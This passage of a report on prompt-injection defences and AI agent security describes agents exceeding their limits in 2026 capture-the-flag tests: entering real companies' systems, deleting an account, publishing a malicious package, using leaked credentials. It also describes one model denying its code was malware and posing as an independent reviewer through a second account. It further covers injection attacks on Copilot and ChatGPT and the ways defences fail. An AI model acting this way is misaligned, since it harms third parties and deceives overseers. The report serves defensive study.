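- a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted;
- each injection causes a single tool call, at a moment that doesn't depend on the secrets;
- the attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their timing or the refused requests;
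- every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the software that enforces the fence.

The first condition excludes agents whose model chooses each step during the task, as in the loop in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The last condition fails if the agent has a browser that the software doesn't control, and security tests in 2026 showed that developers can be wrong about whether a system is isolated. The theorem also covers only leaks, so an injection that deleted all Alice's mail without disclosing anything would not violate it.

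The definition can be lenient. Suppose an assistant's job includes telling callers whether they have guessed a PIN correctly, and an injection makes it reveal the whole PIN. The disclosure counts as secure because, for any two PINs, some honest guess would have told them apart. Yet an honest caller would have needed thousands of guesses to learn the PIN. The paper points this out and defines a stricter version.

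A fence also stops the assistant from replying to the email it has just read if the reply needs a tool that the fence withdrew. The definition doesn't account for this loss, so a monitor that refused every request would satisfy it.

### Who writes the policy

Someone has to decide which tools are risky and which recipients are acceptable. CaMeL uses handwritten policies for each of AgentDojo's settings, but a general-purpose assistant may have to use a new tool every day. Several other systems have the agent's own model write the rules for each request. In Progent, the model writes a policy on which tool calls to allow. In IPIGuard, it writes a graph of the calls to make, and in DRIFT, it writes an expected sequence of calls and a checklist. Ordinary code then enforces whatever the model has written.

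Xu and colleagues tested these systems on the same 15 models as CaMeL. The models often wrote rules that let attacks through, and Progent's policies failed on 14 of the 15. Larger models didn't write safer policies. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because larger models followed injections more readily and their policies didn't compensate. However, none of these models is among the strongest. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that in Progent's own evaluation with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of completed tasks.

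Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, which takes its policy from the tools' descriptions. It treats a tool as read-only if its name and description begin with verbs such as "get" or "search", and as one that changes something if either begins with a verb such as "send" or "pay". It refuses to use a tool that it can't classify. The model has to commit to a list of changes before it reads any outside text, and fixed code then carries out each change only if its recipient, amount or destination appears word for word in the owner's request. Bob's address isn't in Alice's request, so CapLite would ask her to confirm it.

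| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 |

The zero follows from the design if the tool descriptions are accurate and the code is correct. CapLite guarantees only that injected text can't add a change or give one a recipient, amount or destination that the owner didn't specify. Injected text can still alter the date of a payment, the wording of a message or the answer that the owner reads. Xu and colleagues left out 20 test cases per model in which the attacker only wanted a sentence to appear in the final answer, because CapLite doesn't defend against that.

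More than half of the tasks were not completed under this design, though much of the loss came from the small models' poor planning. Requests for confirmation, which nobody answered in the experiment, accounted for only 8 to 12% of the failures. When the researchers removed the final check on recipients and amounts, the completion rate for eight of the models rose by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

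### A rule checker between a language model and a robot

Robots that take orders in ordinary language raise the same problem with physical consequences. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a checker placed between the language model that plans a robot's movements and the robot. CaMeL assumes that the user means well and that the danger comes from outside text, whereas RoboGuard also has to stop a user who jailbreaks the planner.

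The designer first writes general rules, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. A second language model, which never sees the user's messages, receives these rules and a map of what the robot has found around it. It turns each rule into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for what must always or never happen. If the map shows a chemical spill in region 2, for instance, the formula might be

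G ¬goto(region_2),

which means "at all times, do not go to region 2". Ordinary software checks the planner's proposal against all the formulas together. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out, and if not, the software substitutes behaviour that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always obeys the formulas, whatever the planner proposed.

RoboGuard's simulated tests covered seven kinds of harmful order, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. The robot's planner refused nearly all of these when the user asked plainly. With an automated jailbreak, it produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases, and RoboGuard reduced the rate at which the robot carried them out to 2.3%. This rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings and adapt to them. On a real wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to 0% over 35 harmful orders,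 though zero failures in 35 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 8%. The robot still completed all the safe tasks.

The proof is consistent with the 2.3% because it covers only the enforcement of the formulas. The software always enforced them, but the model that wrote them sometimes left out a danger. In some tests, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the researchers stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard therefore guarantees that the robot will follow the formulas, but the assurance that it will avoid harm is only statistical. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, since it can't protect a person the robot hasn't detected.

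Other checkers have the same structure. *LabGuard* (2026) translates a laboratory's written safety rules into checks that pass, modify or block each action a robot proposes. In *SLoSa* (2026), a robot arm receives only plans that a formal verifier has accepted, but the rules govern the order of its actions, not whether the arm hits something on the way. Blocking unsafe actions can also prevent a system from finishing its task, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes. Like the thermostat, a fixed limit on a robot's speed or force, built into its motors, would need no translation from language.

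### What a correct restriction still permits

The largest gap is that an injection can still alter text meant for the owner to read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to send the day's schedule to its owner's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule. Costa and colleagues note that an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The owner could then miss a deadline even though every tool call complied with the policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of three gaps in CaMeL. The other two are side channels, such as the timing of the system's actions, and trust in the owner's first message, which may contain text pasted from someone else.

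CaMeL, FIDES and CapLite also do not stop an owner who wants to cause harm. If she asks for a hundred threatening emails, the program will send them, because the request comes from a trusted source and the words are her own. The only protection at this level is to withhold the tool or limit its use, for example to ten emails a day to people who have written to her first. Such a limit would also hinder legitimate uses, such as sending wedding invitations.

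### Whether such a system is still general-purpose

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They describe their designs as ways to stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, and recommend choosing one to suit each application. This agrees with the sceptics' claim that generality and a strict guarantee are incompatible.

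CaMeL is a harder case because its owner can still ask in ordinary language for anything a program could do with her tools, which is far more than the action selector allows. But she can't delegate decisions to text written by strangers. This may hardly matter to someone who mostly gives complete instructions. On WASP, a test in which agents comment on or upvote posts on websites that contain injections, Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for approval. It completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because the injected text that disrupted the ordinary agent never reached it. An owner who says "deal with my inbox" loses much more, because what she wants done depends on what is in the emails.

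Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic, because they found that many tasks depend less on outside information than they appear to. A good planner can anticipate most of what will appear on a screen, so restricted systems should improve as models do. *Twin Agent* (2026) relaxes the restriction for work that is hard to plan in advance, such as software engineering. One agent explores the untrusted material and may send short hints to another, which does the work. This design preserved much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks, but the paper offers no formal guarantee. Longer hints also make the agent more useful but less secure.

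Some tasks will be a problem for any planner. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL without its policies, the planner wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, using any of the tools. The program was faithful to the request, but it let anyone who could edit the file control the assistant. With the policies on, both the attack and the task fail. The owner can endorse the file, but she has to read it first, which is part of the work she wanted to hand over.

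## What deployed assistants show: Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Atlas and later agents

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, works with real inboxes, whereas those in AgentDojo are simulated. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a stranger could use Copilot to steal a firm's data by emailing one of its employees. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

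### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, describes an attacker who has no account at the firm and cannot query Copilot directly. The employee's Copilot can read her email and the files she has access to. The attacker sends her an email containing a prompt injection. If Copilot comes across it while answering one of her questions, data from her other emails and files could leave the firm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw could expose anything in Copilot's context, the text the software gathers for the model to work from.

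The researchers called this the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI system. The employee didn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything, but she did have to use Copilot in the ordinary way. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, but both recorded that an attacker needed no privileges and no help from the user.

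Copilot already had several safeguards. According to the case study, they included a classifier that looked for injections in incoming text, a filter that removed some content from answers, and browser rules against loading material from unapproved sites. The researchers' email got data past all of them. OpenAI has since written that classifiers of incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks. EchoLeak also suggests that an assistant can be unsafe even if it only reads and answers. The employee had asked Copilot a question and had not told it to send anything.

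Microsoft says nobody was harmed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the company's statement that attackers had not exploited the flaw, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports its statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive data. Microsoft runs the service, so it is better placed than anyone to know, but outsiders cannot check its claims.

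Customers might not notice such a theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that investigates questions on the web and can connect to a user's Gmail. In repeated controlled tests, researchers extracted inbox data every time. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and her employer's security software might have recorded nothing. A firm that finds no theft in its own logs therefore has little evidence that none occurred.

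Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft made the change on its own servers and that customers had nothing to install. The change could have been to the model or to the software around it, and the two give different assurance. A model retrained not to follow instructions in emails like Aim's might still follow them if they were worded differently. Software that blocks the route Aim used to send data out would block it whatever an email got the model to do, though other routes may remain.

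Some flaws lie entirely in the software around the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, which Microsoft disclosed in May 2026. The toolkit turned a model's output into tool calls in a way that could let an injection run unauthorised code. Better training might have made the model less likely to trigger the flaws, but it would not have fixed the toolkit.

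### Atlas and OpenAI's admission

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, ChatGPT looks at web pages and clicks and types for the user. By default, it has access to the sites she has logged in to. When Atlas launched in 2025, OpenAI's head of security called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison welcomed the openness of the statement.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) goes further, saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". A deterministic guarantee is close to what the sceptics mean by a strict one, so OpenAI conceded much of their case about a general-purpose agent it was already selling. OpenAI promises to keep reducing the risk and to make attacks harder to mount.

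Its long-term goal is for people to trust the agent as they would trust "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Willison answers that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because a friend who abused that trust would face social consequences. Freestone makes the same point about soldiers. In Fortune (2025), the security researcher Eriksen objects that traditional browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, whereas a browser with an agent lets a page's content shape what the browser does.

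OpenAI looks for weaknesses with an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded when an attack succeeds. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the Atlas agent would reason and act. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before finalising it. It has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from the public. It found kinds of attack that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and some of them steered the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

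When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the next version of the agent to resist it and looks for possible changes to monitoring and other safeguards. The December announcement accompanied one such update, which had already gone to every Atlas user.

This is a sensible way to run a service, and the automated attacker seems far better than people at finding attacks. OpenAI later reported that a successor called GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in one test against the older model GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for humans. But the loop fixes only the weaknesses the attacker finds, and its value depends on OpenAI's attacker staying ahead of everyone else's. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use it, but they can still use an ordinary model to find attacks, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did.

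### What OpenAI asks Atlas users to give up

OpenAI also recommends limits on the agent. Logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's accounts, is the strongest because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. An injection can't make the agent forward mail from an account it isn't logged in to. This is Hardy's remedy applied to a browser. But the agent also can't do anything that requires an account, which rules out most of the errands people would like to delegate.

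The second limit is that the agent is meant to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI tells users to check the details when it asks. This depends on users' attention, which was poor among Anthropic's paid testers, and it may also depend on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, explains that OpenAI trains the model to follow a confirmation policy, which the deployed agent receives as instructions. If nothing else enforces the policy, the agent asks for approval only when the model follows text in its context, and Yue's instruction had the same weakness.

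OpenAI's third recommendation is to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which is nearly the same as "deal with my inbox". The advice is sound, since a vague request leaves more room for a stranger's text to influence the result. But an owner who follows it accepts some of the limits on generality that the sceptics say safety requires.

### Published rates of resistance

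Developers now publish figures for how often their models withstand injection. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from September 2026, distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect attacks, in which the instruction comes from a third party's content. Indirect attacks are the ones that matter for an email assistant. OpenAI tested both kinds with attacks generated by GPT-Red. The card also reports results from Gray Swan, a security company whose benchmark measures how often at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

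OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, to the card on 22 September. Cross gives GPT-6 Sol's resistance as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, and credits the second figure to the blog CellCog's analysis of the card. The figure for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The Decoder took the Claude figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

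| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted | Gray Swan: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 99.95% | 96.23% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 2.0% |

Indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time against GPT-6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra, about a fourteenth as often. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%, so most of the improvement between generations went to users of Astra, the more expensive model. People who choose GPT-6 Sol to save money get a less secure assistant.

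OpenAI both trains and tests its models on GPT-Red's attacks, which probably raises their scores. The Gray Swan benchmark is therefore a useful check, and Astra looks more vulnerable on it. The 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's version came from public competitions held earlier in 2026. Anthropic may have used a different selection, so the table is weak evidence that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but better evidence that both companies' models have improved.

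Opus 5 also withstood every attack in a test of 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have solved prompt injection for browser agents. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Some attacks do still work on Opus 5, as its 2.0% failure rate on Gray Swan's broader test shows.

Google described a similar approach for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, combining training on attacks, separate detectors of malicious instructions and safeguards elsewhere in the system. It said the training had significantly strengthened the model's defences. That statement does not include a rate, which an owner would need to compare Gemini with the models in the table.

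### What happens over 25 attempts

At 97.13% resistance, the formula for repeated attempts gives

1 − 0.9713^25 ≈ 0.52,

so an attacker who tried 25 times would have about a 52% chance of at least one success. Against Astra, the same 25 attempts would give him about 5%, and he would need nearly 350 to reach 52%. These figures help to show how different 97% and 99.8% are. They are poor predictions of what would happen to a particular inbox, because the formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

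Suppose Sol always failed in one kind of situation and never in any other, and that such situations made up 2.87% of the test. The average would still be 97.13%. But an attacker with 25 attempts against a single owner's set-up would either succeed on the first or fail on all 25, and his overall chance of success would be 2.87%, not 52%. The average doesn't show where the real chance lies between these two figures.

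Results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 that is now well out of date, lie between the two. VentureBeat reported that attackers in one test succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, so attacks evidently succeeded early in some scenarios and almost never in others. Additional safeguards lowered the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%, which is a real improvement but still poor protection against a patient attacker.

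A rate measured with one set of attacks also doesn't carry over to another. Putting OpenAI's rates for indirect attacks into the formula gives a 44% chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Astra. The measured figures on Gray Swan's attacks were 27% and 8.5%, so the estimate was too high for Sol and too low for Astra.

One successful attack can also lead to others. An attacker can reuse an email that works, and, more troublingly, an injection can spread itself. Cross cites a report by the company Adversa AI that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, found injections that made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the injection into its own replies, files and Slack messages. These copies then reach other agents from a colleague's account, without any further effort from the attacker.

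Most people's email also contains few attacks as good as those in a benchmark, which testers select or refine because they are likely to work. The chance that Sol will mishandle tomorrow's mail depends partly on how many attacks arrive, so the 2.87% doesn't measure it. A benchmark may understate the danger to people whom an attacker might target deliberately, such as a journalist or a company treasurer, because a determined attacker would keep revising his emails.

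### How independent the tests are

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a large public competition, run by Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents through emails, documents and other outside content. This has an advantage over a developer's own tests because the attackers have reasons to succeed and don't work for the company that made the model. The study also allows comparisons across developers. But employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, along with staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, so some of the writers work for companies whose models were tested. Gray Swan also evaluates models in collaboration with OpenAI.

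The evidence about prompt injection comes from a small group of connected organisations. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs study, and both OpenAI and Anthropic rely on Gray Swan for their outside figures. This does not mean that the numbers are wrong. Rival companies would probably object to a test that favoured one of them, and government testers have no product to sell.

The experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, in which refined emails usually worked, are less reassuring. The models they tested are older than Astra and Opus 5, which explains some of the difference, but the kind of attack may explain more. Their emails contained false claims of permission, whereas many benchmark attacks contain an instruction that the owner plainly didn't give. A model's score against those benchmark attacks is weak evidence of how well it resists false claims of permission, and an owner can't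 easily tell which kind of attack a published percentage refers to.

Developers' reporting has improved. In VentureBeat's comparison of three developers in early 2026, only one had published how success grows with repeated attempts. By September, OpenAI was reporting results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

### Dots

OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September 2026, less than a day after it delayed the model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). In December, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, Fortune reported. Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and works through the accounts its owner connects. It looks for things to do, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often hands parts of a job to other agents. Its uses include scheduling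 meetings and making travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

This gives a dot much broader authority than Atlas had nine months earlier, when OpenAI was advising users not to let an agent take whatever action their email needed. A dot reads email as it arrives, without waiting for its owner to ask, so OpenAI tested how dots handled malicious messages. In 100 runs, dots received 50,000 simulated emails. GPT-Red had written 16,600 of these, about a third, to make the dots disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red refined each email based on how the dot had handled the previous one, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

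These results are far better than any reported for the agents of 2025. If the 16,600 attacks were independent, the true success rate of such attacks would very probably be below 0.02%. But the attacks came in 100 batches, and the emails in each batch shared one agent and one history. If the outcome depends more on the agent's situation than on the wording of each email, the test had only 100 trials, and zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

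The human testers had more success. Dots withstood their hidden instructions and their attempts to get data sent to outside addresses, but early tests revealed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. Although GPT-Red failed 16,600 times, OpenAI knows of attacks that can work, and it acknowledges in the card that it is still working on "known vulnerabilities". It judges the release appropriate because the remaining attacks typically took a lot of setting up, and either a very permissive owner or advanced techniques across several channels. They were also often hard to reproduce.

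Even a low success rate can harm many people when an assistant is widely used. If one attack email in 100,000 succeeded, OpenAI's test of 16,600 attack emails would have had about an 85% chance of finding no successes. But if a million owners each received one such email a month, about ten would be victims every month. The true rate could be lower, or an attacker could find one email that works on nearly everybody, which would make the average meaningless.

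Some of OpenAI's other tests involved no attacker. In one, a dot carried out a first task, then five or ten related ones, and then a final task, while the limits on what it was allowed to do changed. Often it had to infer these limits from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI found no severe breaches. Moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI notes that a reasonable user might not strongly object to these. But an agent that is always on will carry out far more than ten tasks, and the test doesn't show whether the rate levels off.

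### Evidence of real losses

Companies have kept releasing broader agents while admitting that some attacks will work. The risk may be small in practice, and people still find email worth using even though email fraud has never been solved. Or companies may accept the risk because they earn money from each release while users bear most of the losses. Their decisions show what they think of the risk, but they have too large a financial interest for those decisions to be evidence of its size.

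A count of the losses would be better evidence. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach through prompt injection, but that average is hard to interpret without knowing how many breaches it covers and how anyone established that injection caused them. The article also describes the theft of $40 million from Step Finance in January 2026, but as Cross says, no AI agent was involved. EchoLeak, which Cross calls the clearest example in a real product, has no known victims.

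The absence of known victims has several possible explanations. Criminals may have found ordinary fraud easier. Safeguards may have stopped most attempts, or companies may have fixed the flaws in time, as Microsoft says it did. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed, which is plausible for attacks like ShadowLeak that leave no trace on the victim's side. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many injections reach assistants, how many succeed, and what the victims lose. The companies that run the assistants can estimate the first two, while victims know what they lost but may not know that an assistant was the cause.

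The losses most clearly caused by particular agents, in Yue's inbox and at PocketOS, involved no attacker. Such accidents are easier to notice than covert data theft, so they may be overrepresented. Still, they show that a product could resist every injection and do harm anyway.

### Autonomy in the three products

The three products restrict their agents in different ways, and the restrictions cost their owners different things.

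| Product | Main limits | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Access only to what the employee can read; filters on incoming text and on answers; browser rules | Some links and other content in answers |
| Atlas agent mode (2025) | Optional logged-out use; confirmation of purchases and emails; advice to give specific tasks | Errands that need an account; time; open-ended requests |
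| Dots (2026) | The owner's own rules; a confirmation policy; a second model that reviews certain actions; no contact with outside agents unless the owner asks for it | Some time for approvals, and some actions that the second model wrongly blocks |

Copilot's users gave up the least, and its safeguards failed. Users of Atlas's logged-out mode must give up the most, but they get the firmest assurance. For dots, OpenAI relies more on the judgement of the agent and the second model. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that owners can set and a separate check before the agent acts. In OpenAI's tests, that check was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the owner had authorised an action, which is the difficulty in the refund case.

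Some evidence supports relying on the model's judgement. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments. Without the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol produced them in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra, the newer model, did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, and asking for confirmation made little difference to Astra. It made no visible difference to Astra's rate of data disclosures, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

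OpenAI chose hard cases, so these rates are higher than owners would see in ordinary use. Still, an owner can't make Astra much safer by answering more of its questions under this policy. She can reduce the damage by connecting fewer accounts, and if the software enforces that limit, nothing in an email can undo it. OpenAI's test cases included owners who had told their dot never to ask for permission and to work entirely alone. Such owners get the most out of an agent that is always on, but the remaining attacks typically needed a very permissive owner, among other conditions.

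## The 2026 security tests in which models broke into real systems

Disconnecting an assistant from an account protects the account only if it actually removes the connection. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies learned that test environments they had believed were sealed were open to the internet. They also learned that their models had used this access to break into other organisations' computers, although nobody had written a hostile prompt.

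The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Developers run them before a release to learn how well a model can hack, so they turn off the filters that would normally block such work. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, had built the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and the prompt set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Internet access was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

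In July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic at first managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts until then. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 96% chance of including none of the six. In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed.

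### The four incidents

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers all seven runs. The runs make up four incidents because four of them attacked the same company. The models received essentially the same instruction each time, but they encountered different signs that their surroundings were real and interpreted them differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target with nearly the same name as a real company. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found the real company's website and noted in its written reasoning that the site and its users were real. But it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable. In the most aggressive of the four runs, it downloaded users' data, deleted a user's account, and stopped only when it lost access.

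Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, and wait for a fictional employee to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real registry would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the scenario was staged. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

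An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model checked whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence suggested it was real, but the model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It mistook neighbouring computers for other contestants' targets, broke into one and downloaded files. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

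An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It realised the exercise had become impossible and tried to end it with a command for that purpose, but the command failed because Anthropic's software was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. It also entered an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. It raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning steps.

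### The same error at Meta, OpenAI and Google

Meta confirmed a similar breach on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the victim's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's tests after being told they couldn't.

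In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. The fictional target again shared a real company's name, and the model stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's system. Google learned of this in late July but confirmed it only in September, when the Wall Street Journal was about to report it. Willison records that Google had thought disclosure unnecessary because the model did no harm and withdrew. That is a lenient definition of harm, since the model had already guessed its way into a protected system.

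Four developers therefore had the same kind of accident through one contractor. Irregular says it has since fixed all the known problems.

### From operational failure to recklessness

In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that they should stop, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

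The evidence comes mostly from replaying the transcripts with changes. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its run, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only 1% of its actions. In another test, the researchers added evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, so the false belief that the target wasn't real was only part of the problem.

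In a replay, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%. Proceeding was reckless even at 5%, because the model risked attacking a stranger's computer to gain only a point in an exercise.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the exercise. Two findings call for some caution about the models' candour. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Using tools that examine the model's internal state, Anthropic also found weak evidence that it was less certain than it sounded.

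The finding also doesn't cover a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project. After somebody warned that the code was malware, the model denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who supported the denial. The institute knows of no resulting harm. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, so no boundary had failed there.

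### The false sentence in the prompt

Natural language contributed to the accident through a false statement, not through the ambiguity that Freestone describes. The sentence "You have no internet access" was clear but untrue. It gave the models a reason to misread what they found, because a model that believes it can't reach the internet will tend to mistake a real website for an imitation.

Bayes's rule gives an idea of how much evidence should overcome that excuse. Suppose a model trusts the prompt enough to start with odds of 999 to 1 against a real connection, and each sign that the connection is real is only twice as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. Ten independent signs would bring the odds to about even, and 20 would make the model 99.9% sure that the connection was real. In practice the signs aren't independent, because a designer who fakes one convincing detail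 will probably fake others. Test designers do add realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, most of them after it had reached the internet, and never systematically checked whether the connection was real.

Anthropic now advises testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims. If a claim is wrong and the model finds an open connection, it has to decide whether the connection is real, whereas a model given the instruction only has to leave the connection alone.

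Such instructions worked well in some replays. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate, because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that prohibited access reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

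A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Yue's assistant lost her instruction when software shortened the conversation, but these reminders lost much of their influence while still in the context. The researchers inserted them into runs that were already going wrong, so a rule given at the start might hold better, but it would have to hold for hundreds of turns.

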